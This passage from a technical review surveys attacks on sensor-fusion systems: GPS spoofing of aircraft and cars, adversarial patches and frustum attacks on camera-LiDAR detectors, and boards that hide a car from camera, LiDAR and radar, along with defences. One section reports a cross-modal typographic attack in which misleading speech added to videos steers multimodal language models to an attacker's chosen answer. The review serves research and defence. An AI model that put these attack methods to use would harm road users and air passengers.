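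An attacker who knows the alarm settings can stay just below them. Shen and colleagues calculate that this allows a sideways error of 0.7 metres, rising to 0.99 metres if the attacker can time the attack to coincide with an average lane-detector error, and to 1.29 metres with one of the detector's rare large errors. All three are below the 1.3 metres needed to leave the local roads in their recordings, but 0.9 metres would have been enough on the narrower lanes that the FusionRipper study assumed. However, such an attacker would need to predict the camera's errors and control the fused position exactly, which FusionRipper cannot do.

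The defence also depends on visible lane markings. This limits it only slightly against FusionRipper, because the attacker cannot choose where a take-over happens. Of 1,813 attack starting points, only 15 led to success on a stretch without markings. LD³ also stopped the car safely when an attack misled the lane detector alone, but the study excludes attackers who deceive GPS and the camera together. When an attack is detected, the car still stops in its lane, possibly on a highway.

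### Jamming and spoofing in aviation

Aviation provides far more field evidence than road vehicles do. *Global Navigation Satellite System Outage and Alterations* (2026), a July bulletin from the European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA, reports that interference has become more frequent, severe and sophisticated since February 2022. It distinguishes spoofing from jamming, which drowns out satellite signals so that the receiver loses its position. Crews usually notice jamming at once because systems fail, but spoofing can go unnoticed for some time. No cockpit alert distinguishes between the two.

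The most detailed account of the consequences is OPSGROUP's *Report of the 2024 GPS Spoofing Workgroup* (2024). OPSGROUP is an association for people in international flight operations, and 950 pilots, controllers, engineers and officials took part in the workgroup. They concluded that almost all the spoofing came from military units trying to confuse drones, missiles or ships, and they found no case of anyone deliberately targeting a civil aircraft. The aviation record therefore shows how untargeted false signals affect systems that combine several sources. A signal designed to mislead a particular aircraft might do more damage.

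Satellite receivers already use redundancy as a defence. They compute the position repeatedly, leaving out one satellite each time, to find any satellite whose signal is inconsistent with the others. This detects a single faulty satellite, but it can miss spoofing, because one ground transmitter can imitate every satellite at once with false signals that are consistent with one another. Ten tracked satellites are therefore not ten independent sources during a spoofing attack.

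### How one false signal spreads

The receiver sends the false position and time to other equipment over the aircraft's data connections. OPSGROUP counted at least 16 essential systems that use GPS. The table shows several of them.

| System | What it takes from GPS | Effect of a false signal | What remains independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight management computer | Position | Shifted map, unexpected turns | Inertial sensors and ground beacons |
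| Hybrid inertial reference | Corrections for drift | Wrong or failed position | A separate, purely inertial position |
| Look-ahead terrain warning | Position and altitude | False orders to pull up | Basic warnings from a radio altimeter |
| Clock and text messaging | Time | Ground systems may reject messages | Voice radio |
| Position broadcast (ADS-B) | Position | False location on other people's screens | Ground radar |

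The flight management computer, which guides the aircraft along its route, can take its position from several sources. Many newer versions look for the source that reports the highest accuracy, and a spoofed receiver can report very high accuracy. The computer also checks radio beacons on the ground against a stored list of their locations. If its position estimate places the aircraft elsewhere, it rejects the real beacons as too distant. FusionRipper had the same effect on LiDAR, because both systems checked a genuine source against an estimate that a false source had already corrupted.

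Older inertial reference systems take no GPS input in flight, so spoofing does not affect them unless the crew sets their starting position from a false signal on the ground. Since about 2010, some manufacturers have fitted hybrid units that use GPS to correct the slow drift of the inertial sensors. This correction improves accuracy in normal conditions but removes the independence from GPS that makes an inertial system useful as a backup. The units still calculate a purely inertial position, which drifts but is not affected by the false signal.

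False terrain warnings cause the most concern. The look-ahead system compares the aircraft's position and altitude with a terrain database, and a false altitude can trigger a command to pull up while the aircraft is in level cruise. According to EASA, some crews have responded with steep climbs that air traffic control had not approved. A command to pull up takes priority over warnings about other aircraft, so a false one can suppress a traffic warning just as the aircraft climbs into airspace that another aircraft is using.

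Pilots can set the flight management computer to ignore GPS, but the receiver continues to feed other systems directly. The terrain warning is therefore still exposed to false signals, though many believe this setting protects it. On some aircraft, even the weather radar gets its GPS data through the terrain-warning computer. A wrong clock, a terrain alarm and a shifted map can all come from one receiver, though they look like separate faults on the instrument panel.

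Controllers at one unnamed centre filed 2,021 reports of GPS interference between January and July 2024, and the centre classified 595 of them as spoofing. In 382 cases, controllers had to direct an aircraft because it could no longer navigate by itself. The centre attributed 36 terrain warnings and eight climbs without clearance to spoofing.

### Effects after the aircraft has left the area

False data can stay in a receiver's memory after the spoofing ends. To turn a satellite's signal into a distance, the receiver needs that satellite's orbit, which it downloads and stores with a time stamp. A spoofer can supply false orbits for satellites that are still below the horizon, with time stamps several hours in the future. When the aircraft leaves the spoofed area, the receiver picks up real satellites whose stored orbits are correct, and its position looks normal again.

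An hour or more later, some of the other satellites rise. The receiver compares time stamps and keeps the false data because its stored orbits appear newer than the real ones. As more satellites with false stored orbits replace the good ones, the position estimate gets worse. By then, the check for a single faulty satellite is of little use because most of the satellites in view may seem faulty.

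OPSGROUP presents this as a worst case that depends on the receiver's design. It cites a flight from Delhi to Newark on 1 August 2024 that encountered spoofing early on and showed a jagged, disrupted track for the rest of the journey. A mixture of true and false satellite data would explain the pattern. Only a complete reset reliably clears the memory, and crews often cannot do one in flight.

Lasting effects are common even without this mechanism. *GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026), from the airlines' trade association IATA, examined about 370,000 flights and found that receivers exposed to interference often took more than 30 minutes to recover. EASA warns that interference can cause misleading positions during a later approach to land, and can leave receivers unusable for the rest of the flight. An aircraft that meets interference near the Black Sea can therefore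 reach the North Atlantic without the precise navigation it needs to fly close to other traffic there, so controllers leave more space around it or send it lower.

### How often it happens

IATA counts losses of the GPS signal using data recorded on board rather than pilots' reports. It found 28.1 losses per 1,000 flights in 2021 (from August), 56.1 in 2024 and a provisional 57.1 in 2025. FAA's *GPS Interference*, a set of slides from the US aviation regulator, gives a rate similar to the 2021 figure, with about 150,000 losses in 5 million flights between June 2022 and June 2023, or about 30 per 1,000. Both series mainly reflect jamming. A receiver that accepts a false position has not lost its signal, so these counts can leave out spoofing. IATA is still developing a separate measure for it.

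Researchers detect spoofing by looking for impossible movements in the positions that aircraft broadcast. On this basis, OPSGROUP reported about 300 spoofed flights a day in January 2024 and about 1,500 a day by August. The method misses some cases, so the true number could be higher. In April 2026, Benoit Figuet, whose company supplied the 2024 data, put the number of flights affected by GPS interference at around 900 a day (Hunt, *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits*). His figure covers GPS interference in general, not just spoofing, so the 2024 and 2026 figures don't establish a trend.

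Counts based on reports are much smaller than estimates from aircraft broadcasts. Aviation Week's *Spoofing* quotes a manager at Honeywell, which sells navigation equipment, as saying that EASA recorded 6,000 spoofing events in 2024, a quarter of them during approach, and that the real number is thought to be 50 times higher. That would be about 820 a day, which is of the same order as the broadcast estimates.

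Reports have also become a poor guide to trends. EASA (2026) allows airlines to stop reporting jamming that had no effect on safety, because the volume of reports had become a burden, but still asks them to report every spoofing event. A fall in jamming reports could therefore reflect the new guidance rather than less jamming. To compare regions, EASA instead measures the share of aircraft whose broadcasts show a sharp loss of position quality. Its list for the week to 25 November 2026 contained 43 affected regions, with Ankara at the top, and marked six of them for spoofing.

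### Backup aids and distrusted alarms

Aircraft have kept flying despite the interference. When EASA (2026) announced an action plan with the air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL in March, it said that aircraft can operate safely without satellite navigation, though with less resilience. Crews can instead use inertial navigation, ground beacons, instrument landing systems and directions from controllers. In its July bulletin, EASA did not classify the interference as an unsafe condition that would justify compulsory measures. Finnair's chief flight instructor told Hunt that interference was a daily nuisance that pilots were trained to manage.

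Ground-based navigation aids do not depend on satellite signals, so they still work when those signals are false, but they have to be maintained. Finnair suspended flights to Tartu in Estonia for a month in 2024 while the airport improved its ground-based landing aids. The number of ground beacons has been slowly falling because satellite navigation seemed to make them unnecessary. Controllers can also give only limited help, because one controller may have to guide several affected aircraft at once.

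The official advice largely aims to restore independence between systems. EASA tells crews to check their position against non-satellite navigation aids and satellite time against another clock. Before an aircraft enters an affected area, airlines should make sure that backups work and that any system used in place of a broken one does not itself rely on satellites. Manufacturers should assess what happens when several systems fail together. OPSGROUP suggests disconnecting the flight computer and the clock from GPS before the interference begins, and setting a wristwatch to the correct time before departure.

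False terrain warnings are harder to deal with. Some airlines let crews switch off the look-ahead function at cruising altitude, which stops the false alarms but also removes the protection until someone turns it back on. If crews leave it on, they learn that it is often wrong. OPSGROUP found that pilots had started to doubt the warnings and react more slowly. It feared that they would also hesitate over the basic warnings, which use a radio altimeter and remain reliable during spoofing. Of the 1,997 crew members who answered its survey, about 70% rated their concern about flight safety as very high or extreme, though worried people may have been more likely to respond.

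The FAA has reached a similar view. Its guide to satellite interference, as quoted in RNT Foundation's *Updated GNSS Interference Resource Guide*, lists mistrust of flight-deck systems and delayed or inaccurate responses to alerts among the possible effects on pilots. Neither body has measured how much slower the responses are. But even a modest loss of trust could matter, because the terrain warning is a last-resort safeguard that has helped reduce collisions with the ground to very low levels over several decades.

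The crash of an Azerbaijan Airlines flight on 25 December 2024 shows how hard it is to isolate the role of interference in an accident. The aircraft lost GPS near Grozny, and its crew reported terrain warnings. Fog made it difficult to land using ground beacons, and the crew gave up after two attempts. The aircraft later lost its main controls and crashed in Kazakhstan, killing at least 38 of the 67 people on board. Russia's president has said that Russian air-defence missiles exploding near the aircraft were responsible. Two navigation specialists told Hunt that the flight would probably have landed at its destination without the interference.

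The second case involved jamming but no reported spoofing. An air ambulance crashed in New Mexico on 14 May 2026, killing four people. According to the U.S. Department of the Interior's *GPS Interference Testing* (2026), the US military was jamming GPS in the area at the time, which may have contributed to the crew's loss of navigation. FlightSafety's *GNSS Interference a Growing Threat in the U.S* notes that the investigators' preliminary report does not establish how far the jamming contributed to the accident.

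## Deceiving a fused vision system through one sensor

Engineers can read off how much weight a Kalman filter gives each source, but they cannot do so for a neural network that detects objects from camera and LiDAR data. Training sets the network's millions of parameters to the values that predict best on recorded drives. Both sensors are nearly always right in those recordings, so training does little to make the network check one against the other.

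In *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries*, Yang, Lin and colleagues trained a network to find cars using a colour image, a depth map from LiDAR, and a second depth map estimated from a pair of cameras. On unaltered data it reached an average precision of 93.5. Average precision runs from 0 to 100 here, and falls when a detector misses objects or reports ones that do not exist. When the researchers attacked only the colour image, the score dropped to 14.3. Both depth maps were still correct, and a network trained on those two alone scored 90.4, so the fused network failed despite having nearly all the information it needed.

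A small calculation, along the lines of one by Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023) in *Fusion Is Not Enough*, explains how this can happen. Each sensor's data first pass through a separate network, which condenses them into features, numbers that respond to patterns such as an edge or a cluster of points. A later layer adds the features together using fixed weights. Suppose the camera feature a and the LiDAR feature b are both close to 1 when a car is present and close to 0 when the road is empty, and the fused feature is

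c = 0.3a + 0.7b

With a car in view, c is 1. The LiDAR has more than twice the camera's weight, but nothing keeps a between 0 and 1. If an altered image lowers a to −3, c falls to −0.2, below its value for an empty road, even though b is still correct. A single false reading can move this sum by any amount, just as it could move the mean of the five distance sensors described earlier.

### Where the sensors meet

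Early fusion produces no separate LiDAR result that could override the camera. Some designs turn image pixels into 3D points and add them to the LiDAR cloud, so an altered image adds false points. In others, the camera software first marks the region where it detects an object, and the system examines only the LiDAR points in that region. If the camera software misses a car, the system never examines the LiDAR points that would have revealed it.

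Feature-level fusion works as in the calculation above, and most leading detectors use it because it is accurate. How far a false camera feature spreads depends on the learned weights and which features the designers merge.

With late fusion, an attack on the camera doesn't change the LiDAR result, so the outcome depends on the rule that combines the two. Cheng and colleagues note that Baidu's Apollo gave more weight to its LiDAR results, which limits the effect of a camera attack but makes a LiDAR attack more effective.

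### Better than one sensor, but still breakable

The evidence on whether fusion helps looks contradictory at first. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2020) found that it usually does. The study compared fused and single-sensor detectors built on the same base network, which had to draw 2D boxes around cars, pedestrians and cyclists in 202 scenes from Waymo's driving data. On unaltered data, mean average precision (the average over object classes, here on a scale from 0 to 1) was 0.361 for the early-fusion detector, 0.350 for a second fused design that merges learned features, 0.322 for the camera alone and 0.238 for the LiDAR alone.

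The researchers then attacked one sensor at a time by slightly changing pixel values or the positions of laser points. The fused detectors usually scored higher than a single-sensor detector under the same attack. Early fusion clearly outperformed feature-level fusion when the attack covered the whole image, but the two were nearly equal under the other attacks.

Adversarial training, the main defence for ordinary image classifiers, worked poorly here. After training on attacked images, the early-fusion detector's score on unaltered data fell from 0.361 to 0.200. The detector also became less robust to image attacks, except for very strong ones that defeated every model, and easier to mislead through the LiDAR, which the training had not covered. Training against LiDAR attacks generally made the detector more vulnerable to image attacks too, though less severely. One possible explanation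 is that a network trained on unreliable images learns to rely more on the LiDAR, so errors in the LiDAR data affect its output more.

Training on attacks against both sensors at once avoided much of this damage but improved robustness only slightly. When Wang and colleagues trained the detectors on attacks that altered only the parts of the data showing cars, the detectors lost less accuracy and often became more robust than when the training attacks covered the whole input.

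Cheng and colleagues attacked only the camera, in the harder task of locating objects in three dimensions. They tested six detectors that combine camera and LiDAR and one that uses cameras alone. Their attacker has full knowledge of the detector and prints an adversarial patch. In one test, they placed the patch on the road seven metres in front of a car waiting at traffic lights, to hide everything nearby. In the other, they attached a patch one metre square to the back of the vehicle ahead, to hide that vehicle.

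| Detector | Road patch: mean average precision | Patch on vehicle: its detection score |
|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion-PKU | 0.824 → 0.353 | 0.712 → 0.168 |
| BEVFusion-MIT | 0.886 → 0.553 | 0.714 → 0.219 |
| TransFusion | 0.758 → 0.759 | 0.655 → 0.070 |
| DeepInteraction | 0.807 → 0.808 | 0.658 → 0.110 |
| UVTR | 0.850 → 0.862 | 0.894 → 0.189 |
| PointAugmenting | 0.724 → 0.716 | 0.734 → 0.177 |
| BEVFormer (cameras only) | 0.519 → 0.514 | 0.955 → 0.095 |

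The patch on the vehicle worked against every detector. Across the six fused detectors, the average score fell from 0.728 to 0.156, below the researchers' 0.3 threshold for counting an object as detected. The road patch affected only the two BEVFusion models. Both process images with a transformer, a network that relates distant parts of an image to one another, so a pattern on the road can disturb the detection of a pedestrian several metres away. The researchers retrained BEVFusion-MIT with its transformer replaced by a network that relates mainly nearby pixels. The sensitive areas then shrank towards the objects, even though the fusion step was unchanged.

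The camera contributed little to normal accuracy. Adding it to LiDAR raised BEVFusion-PKU's score on the full benchmark from 0.649 to 0.679, but in the road-patch test it let the attacker remove more than half of the score.

The two studies are easier to reconcile because they make different comparisons and use different attacks. Wang and colleagues compared a fused detector with a single-sensor detector under the same attack. By that measure, the fused detectors in Cheng's study were also more robust, since the vehicle's score fell by 79% on average with fusion and by 90% with the camera alone. But both kinds of detector usually missed the vehicle, so the advantage would have been little help to a driver. Wang and colleagues also mostly made small changes to the input, while a patch can change the pixels it covers to any colour.

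The choice of baseline matters even more. A car with both cameras and LiDAR is somewhat harder to deceive with a printed pattern than a car that relies on cameras. But adding cameras to a car that relies on LiDAR alone introduces a new weakness, because a flat printed pattern barely changes what a LiDAR measures.

Cheng and colleagues photographed three people standing near a printed road patch and inserted the photographs into recorded drives, keeping the original LiDAR data. The pedestrians' average score fell from 0.672 to 0.217, but the team did not test its patches on a moving car. In a further test, a larger road patch worked at up to nine metres but had almost no effect at ten.

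### Distances a camera cannot check

An attacker who controls only the LiDAR has to place false points where they are consistent with the camera image. Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*, began with attacks that did not account for the camera. These placed a cluster of false laser points on an empty stretch of road, where the image showed nothing. Three of the four fusion models tested reported a false object less than about 5% of the time. The fourth was more vulnerable, but nearly 40% of its detections were false even without an attack.

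The researchers then used the fact that a single camera shows an object's direction but does not measure its distance. Every point on a straight line from the camera to a car 25 metres ahead, and beyond it, lands on the same spot in the image. The box that the camera software draws around the car therefore corresponds to a pyramid in space, with its tip at the lens, and the car could be anywhere inside it. A slice of such a pyramid is called a frustum, which gives the frustum attack its name. False points inside the pyramid match the camera's box at any distance.

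In one example, the car ahead returned 238 genuine laser points. The researchers added 20 false ones about seven metres behind it, and the fused detector placed the car at the false position. Some designs allow only one 3D object for each box in the image, so a false object replaces the real one. The system may brake too late if a car seems further away than it is, or make an emergency stop if the car seems closer.

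In this black-box attack, the attacker needed to know roughly where the target car was but nothing about the software. The researchers simulated more than 75 million attacks on seven detectors, three that use only LiDAR and four that fuse it with a camera. Nearly all target cars 15 to 40 metres away were "attackable", meaning that at least one combination of distance and number of points produced a false object. An attacker with a single attempt would succeed less often. Hiding the real car was harder, but six of the seven detectors could be made to miss about half of the cars at 35 metres.

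The eighth system was Apollo, which uses late fusion. In a driving simulator, attacks sustained over several moments caused errors in its tracking of other vehicles and its control of the car. On real hardware, the researchers moved a cluster of false points towards and away from a target car, but they did not fully demonstrate the attack with both the spoofing device and the target moving.

One existing defence made a new attack possible. It rejects any detected object that too many laser points seem to pass through, because a solid car would block them. An attacker could make the defence reject a real car by placing false points behind it, and this succeeded more than 40% of the time for cars 50 metres away.

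The frustum attack closely fits the theory of false sensors. Camera and LiDAR both measure an object's direction, so each can be used to check the other's measurement. Only the LiDAR measures distance directly, so the camera cannot directly check that distance, just as the speedometers in the earlier example could not reveal a false position. A radar or a second camera at a different angle would add another measurement of distance, which could at least reveal a conflict with the LiDAR.

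### Finding the odd one out

Yang and colleagues tried to make a network do what their first experiment showed it did not do by itself. They added a small network that compares the features from all the inputs and estimates which one, if any, does not fit with the rest. With three inputs it produces four probabilities, o₁ to o₄, which add up to one. The first three are the chances that the camera, the first depth map or the second depth map is corrupted, and the fourth is the chance that all are sound. The system also merges the features in four ways. Three of these, e₁ to e₃, each leave out one input, and e₄ uses them all. The result is

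o₁e₁ + o₂e₂ + o₃e₃ + o₄e₄

If the small network estimates a 90% chance that the camera is the odd one out, the version without the camera makes up 90% of the result. The other 10% can still contain some of the false signal.

To train the system, the researchers attacked each input in turn and kept recalculating the attacks as the defence improved. They left the networks that process each input unchanged, so for car detection they had to train only about 3% of the parameters. They tested three tasks with three inputs each. The table shows results for one attacked input per task, measured by average precision for car detection and by the percentage of correct answers for the other two. The last column gives the score of a network trained without the attacked input, which is roughly the best the defence could achieve.

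| Task | Attacked input | Ordinary fusion | Odd-one-out fusion | Attacked input left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting cars | Colour image | 14.3 | 85.1 | 90.4 |
| Recognising kitchen actions | Video frames | 0.0 | 16.8 | 21.9 |
| Judging a film review as positive or negative | Text | 39.5 | 66.1 | 69.8 |

These were adaptive attacks, computed with full knowledge of the defence. With the defence, car detection on unaltered data fell only from 93.5 to 90.6, and the other two tasks improved slightly. Training on attacked inputs does not explain the whole gain, because two earlier fusion methods that the researchers trained on attacked inputs reached only 4.0 and 57.2 in the car test.

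The defence worked best where the inputs overlapped most. In car detection, the two depth maps and the image show the same objects, and the small network identified an attacked image 93.5% of the time. In the kitchen videos, where the picture, movement and sound often carry different information, it identified attacked frames 73.4% of the time and wrongly flagged an input as attacked in about a third of the unaltered clips.

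Unlike certified fusion, the defence offers no guarantee. The attacks ran for only ten steps, so a longer search might lower the scores. The researchers also altered each input separately in software. On a real car, a printed pattern that corrupts the colour image could also corrupt the depth map estimated from cameras, and the corrupted inputs would then outnumber the LiDAR. A system with only two sensors would have no majority to compare against.

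### Tests from 2026

More recent experiments have found the same weakness, though the most vulnerable sensor varies. Cui and colleagues designed their altered traffic cone to mislead camera and LiDAR together, but they also fed each detector altered data from one sensor and normal data from the other. With DeepInteraction, the camera data alone cut the cone's score from 0.543 to 0.049, while the LiDAR data alone cut it only to 0.366. With BEVFusion, the LiDAR data had the larger effect, cutting the score from 0.443 to 0.241, while the camera data cut it to 0.372. Both detectors use the same two types of sensor, so the difference comes from their design and training. The detectors date from 2022 and 2023, so these experiments tested fairly old models.

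Zhou and colleagues tested five models that combine a camera with radar, two for detecting objects and three for estimating depth, by disturbing one sensor at a time. Strongly blurring the front camera's image reduced both detectors' scores by about a quarter. Under several kinds of blur, the scores levelled off at almost the same value, which probably means the detectors had lost nearly everything the front camera normally contributes and the radar did not make up for it. In one depth model, even the mildest of three levels of vertical motion blur more than tripled the average error.

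Disturbing the radar had much less effect. Deleting 70% of the radar points lowered the detectors' scores by about 3%, and no radar disturbance lowered a detector's score by more than 8%. Zhou and colleagues explain that these models usually look for objects in the image first and then keep only the radar points that match. This filters out false radar data, but it also leaves the models vulnerable to camera disturbances, because the radar can do little to correct the camera. The disturbances in the study were blur, lens distortion and simple errors in the radar data. An attacker who tailored the changes to a particular model could probably do more damage with either sensor.

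An attacker can also deceive a fused system by delaying one sensor's genuine readings, without falsifying any data. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey of attacks on robots and vehicles, describes an experiment called DejaVu that did this. Delaying the LiDAR by a single frame reduced the accuracy of 3D detection by 88.5%, and delaying the camera by three frames reduced the accuracy of tracking objects over time by 73%. The sensor that mattered most therefore depended on the task as well as on the model.

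### Redundant inputs and additional ones

A second input is redundant only when it measures the same quantity as the first. Two depth maps of one street are redundant because either can reveal an error in the other. A camera and a LiDAR are redundant for an object's direction but not for its distance. An input whose information no other input can confirm can improve accuracy on ordinary data, but it also gives an attacker another way to deceive the system.

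A model that takes text, images and sound together often cannot check one input against the others. A video's soundtrack, for example, may mention something that is not on the screen. Chen and Ghadiyaram (2026), in *A Systematic Study of Cross-Modal Typographic Attacks on Audio-Visual Reasoning*, added misleading speech to videos and left the pictures unchanged. On WorldSense, a set of questions that draw on both sound and picture, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash gave the attacker's chosen answer 43.4% of the time, up from 9.5% without the speech. Its accuracy fell from 69.3% to 37.2%.

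On another test, MMA-Bench, the same model gave the attacker's answer to only 0.76% of questions that the picture alone can answer, up from 0.15%, and to 6.7% of questions about sound. One would expect these results if the model relies on speech mainly when the question calls for it. The two tests are not fully comparable, though, because the speech named one of the possible answers on WorldSense but only an object on MMA-Bench.

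Some models were worse at separating the inputs. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a smaller open model, gave the attacker's answer to 24.3% of the purely visual questions, although the correct answer was visible. PandaGPT, an older model, was barely affected on WorldSense, where its rate rose from 25.3% to 25.8%. Chen and Ghadiyaram attribute this to its poor understanding of speech.

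## Deceiving several sensors at once

The attacks in the previous section left at least one sensor with accurate data. In *Navigating Threats*, a survey of attacks on LiDAR, Guesmi and Shafique (2024) call the presence of one such sensor the core assumption behind fused perception. This is a weaker requirement than that of a voting system, which needs a majority of its sensors to be accurate. Other researchers have tested attacks that violate even this assumption by deceiving every sensor at once.

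### One object or several signals

An attacker can deceive every sensor with a single physical object. All the sensors measure the same object, so its effects on the image, the laser points and the radar echo are consistent, and the attacker doesn't have to synchronise separate signals. The object is hard to design because one shape or surface has to mislead several detectors that process very different data. The attacker also has to put it at the scene, where someone may notice or move it.

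An attacker can instead send each sensor its own false signal, for instance projected light for the camera and laser pulses for the LiDAR. The attacker can design each signal separately and leaves nothing on the road. However, this takes separate equipment for each sensor, a clear line of sight, and knowledge of the sensors' relative positions, because the false object has to appear in the same place to all of them. The signals must also stay nearly synchronised as the car moves. Cao and colleagues chose a single object partly to avoid these requirements.

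### An object that camera and LiDAR both miss

Their 2021 method, MSF-ADV, starts from a digital model of a normal object and moves points on its surface, which alters both the image and the laser points. The program searches for the shape S that makes this quantity as small as possible, averaged over many positions and angles:

camera confidence(S) + LiDAR confidence(S) + λ × roughness(S)

Confidence is the score a detector gives for an object being present. The roughness term, with weight λ, keeps the shape smooth enough to print. In the main tests, no point could move more than 2 centimetres in any one direction.

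In the tests that used both sensors, the researchers counted an attack as successful only when both detectors missed the object, since no rule for combining the two results could then recover it. They tested the method in four ways that differed in how much of the attack was physical.

| Test | Object | Sensor data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded street scenes, 100 per object type | Digital cone, bench and toy car | Recordings with the object drawn in | Both sensors missed it in 91–100% of scenes |
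| Full-size vehicle | Printed cube | Real LiDAR, no camera | LiDAR missed it in 107 of 108 frames |
| Miniature road | Printed cone, about one-seventh scale | Real camera and LiDAR | Both missed it at 17 or 18 of 20 positions |
| Driving simulator | Digital cone | Simulated | 100 collisions in 100 runs, against none with a normal cone |

For the recorded scenes, the researchers paired two camera detectors with two LiDAR detectors from Apollo and Autoware, another open-source driving system. They placed each object 7 metres ahead, which is about the braking distance at 40 kilometres per hour. The altered cone and bench always escaped detection, and the altered toy car escaped 91% to 97% of the time.

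The attackers' full knowledge of the detectors helped them succeed. Random dents of similar size hid the cone in only 8% of scenes, so denting it is not enough. A search that used the detectors' scores but could not calculate how each change in shape affected them hid the cone in 9%, even after trying twice as many shapes.

An attacker may not need to design for the exact system, though. Toy cars designed for one pair of detectors also evaded the other pairs about 75% of the time on average. This figure probably overstates how well the attack would transfer to unrelated software, because each pair shared a detector with two of the other three pairs.

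Both physical tests have limits. The full-size test took place early in the project, before the team lost access to the vehicle, and used a 75-centimetre cube instead of the cone. The LiDAR detector, an older Apollo version, also missed an ordinary cube in 15 of 99 frames, so the altered shape does not account for every miss. On the miniature road, the cone stood at the equivalent of 3 to 3.5 metres from the sensors, well inside the braking distance. That test showed that a real camera and a real LiDAR can both miss the same printed object, but it did not show that they would miss it at the range where a car has to react.

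In the simulator, Apollo drove at 30 kilometres per hour, and both detectors missed the cone in every frame. Cao and colleagues did not run the complete attack on a real self-driving car, citing cost and safety. They tested only systems that use rules to combine each detector's results. Cui and colleagues have since used recorded scenes to test attacks on networks that merge camera and LiDAR features.

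Simple defences helped somewhat. Smoothing the camera and LiDAR data cut the cone's success rate to 66% without making the detectors miss normal cones, and retraining a camera detector on altered benches cut the benches' success rate to 69%. Neither test used objects redesigned to overcome the defence, so both defences may work less well against an attacker who adapts to them.

### Adding radar

Cao and colleagues suggested that radar might make the attack harder, although an object's shape affects radar echoes too. *Malicious Attacks against Multi-Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Driving* (Zhu, Miao and colleagues, 2024) tested an attack on all three types of sensor, using small boards with a printed colour pattern and a metal surface. The pattern misleads the camera software, the boards' positions disturb the LiDAR data, and the metal deflects radar waves away from the receiver. The boards do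 not have to cover the whole target, because radar software discards weak echoes to avoid constant false alarms from trees and lamp posts.

The team drove a car with a camera, a LiDAR and a radar towards a stationary car, from 30 metres away to 5 metres, at two locations. Without the boards, each sensor's software detected the stationary car in at least 97% of frames. Two drones then each held a board near the target. Across 351 frames, the LiDAR software detected the car in 4%, the camera software in 7% and the radar software in none. At least one of the three detected it in 10% of frames, so the attack succeeded in 90%. The approaching car's speed, between 8 and 32 kilometres per hour, made little difference. Boards fixed to the target worked about as well as boards held by drones.

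Most of the remaining detections came late. No sensor detected the car from more than 15 metres away. At least one sensor detected it in 5% of frames between 10 and 15 metres, and in 24% between 5 and 10 metres. To avoid false alarms, tracking software typically ignores objects that appear in only a few frames, which helps the attacker here. When the team fed its results into Apollo's planning software, the planned drive ended in a collision at both locations. Without the boards, the self-driving car would have stopped 8 metres short.

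This is much stronger physical evidence than the 2021 study offered, because the boards, the sensors and the approach were all real. However, the collisions were simulated, the attackers had full knowledge of every detector and could choose the place and the target, and the test covered only two locations. In a separate test on 100 recorded scenes with simulated radar, the attack succeeded 94% of the time. Retraining the system to depend less on the positions where boards do the most damage reduced the success rate to 50%.

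An attacker may need to deceive only one sensor, even in a car with several, if the system relies mostly on that one. Zhu and colleagues separately changed the boards' position, which mainly affects the LiDAR, their angle, which mainly affects the radar, and their colour, which mainly affects the camera. They measured how far each change moved the fused result. In a system that combines the sensors' finished conclusions, the three had similar influence, at 37% for LiDAR, 35% for the camera and 28% for radar. Systems that merge the sensors' data earlier often relied mostly on one sensor. LiDAR accounted for 81% of the effect in BEVFusion, and radar for 99% in a camera-radar system called RRPN.

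### What an extra sensor costs the attacker

The sensor proposal implies that attacks become harder as sensors are added, but not how quickly. Each sensor might add only the difficulty of one more trick, or the difficulty might grow faster because all the tricks have to work together.

Zhu and colleagues' recorded scenes allow a rough check on success rates. They compared their attack with two weaker versions and with an earlier attack that places a printed object on the target's roof to deceive camera and LiDAR. The fifth column is the product of the three separate rates, which is the expected success rate if the sensors' misses were unrelated.

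| Attack | Hidden from LiDAR | Hidden from camera | Hidden from radar | Product | Hidden from all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 98% | 97% | 99% | 94% | 94% |
| Boards designed by a general-purpose search | 67% | 79% | 65% | 34% | 34% |
| Boards in random positions | 7% | 55% | 12% | 0.5% | 1% |
| Printed object on the roof | 49% | 99% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The products closely match the observed rates. The second row is the most informative, because the joint rate could have been as high as 65% if the three sensors had tended to miss the car in the same scenes. Here the sensors failed largely independently, unlike the language-model safeguards discussed earlier, which mostly failed on the same requests.

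If success rates multiply, the value of an extra sensor depends on how often the attack deceives each one. An attacker who deceives each sensor 70% of the time would deceive three sensors in 34% of attempts and five in 17%. At 98% per sensor, the attacker would still deceive all five 90% of the time. A sensor that the attack does not affect, like the radar in the last row, reduces success to zero if the car acts on a detection from any single sensor.

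Zhu and colleagues' results suggest that deceiving an extra sensor takes almost no additional material. Against five systems with two sensors, the attack used an average of 2.2 to 2.8 boards per scene, with a total area of 0.20 to 0.24 square metres. Against two systems with three sensors, it used an average of 2.4 and 2.6 boards, with areas of 0.21 and 0.22 square metres. But the search always began with three boards and then removed the parts that contributed least, so these numbers are not the minimum an attacker would need. The systems also differed in other ways besides the number of sensors.

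Design effort may rise more steeply, since every added sensor rules out some designs that would have deceived the others. Measuring this would require adding sensors to one system one at a time and recording how much searching, knowledge and equipment an attacker needed at each step. Neither Cao's team nor Zhu's did this, so it is unknown whether the total resources needed to deceive several sensors are the sum of those needed for each one or more.

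An attacker who uses a separate signal for each sensor has to pay for all the equipment and also coordinate the signals. Zhu and colleagues considered combining existing attacks on the three sensors and judged it close to impossible to keep them synchronised for long enough.

### Matching false objects

*Cross-Modal Phantom* (Khan and Hasan, 2026) examined what would happen if an attacker deceived a camera and a LiDAR sensor at once. An infrared laser creates a false image for the camera while a second device injects matching points into the LiDAR data. The aim is to make both sensors detect the same nonexistent object. The frustum attack also kept false LiDAR points consistent with the camera image, but it relied on a real car being in the scene.

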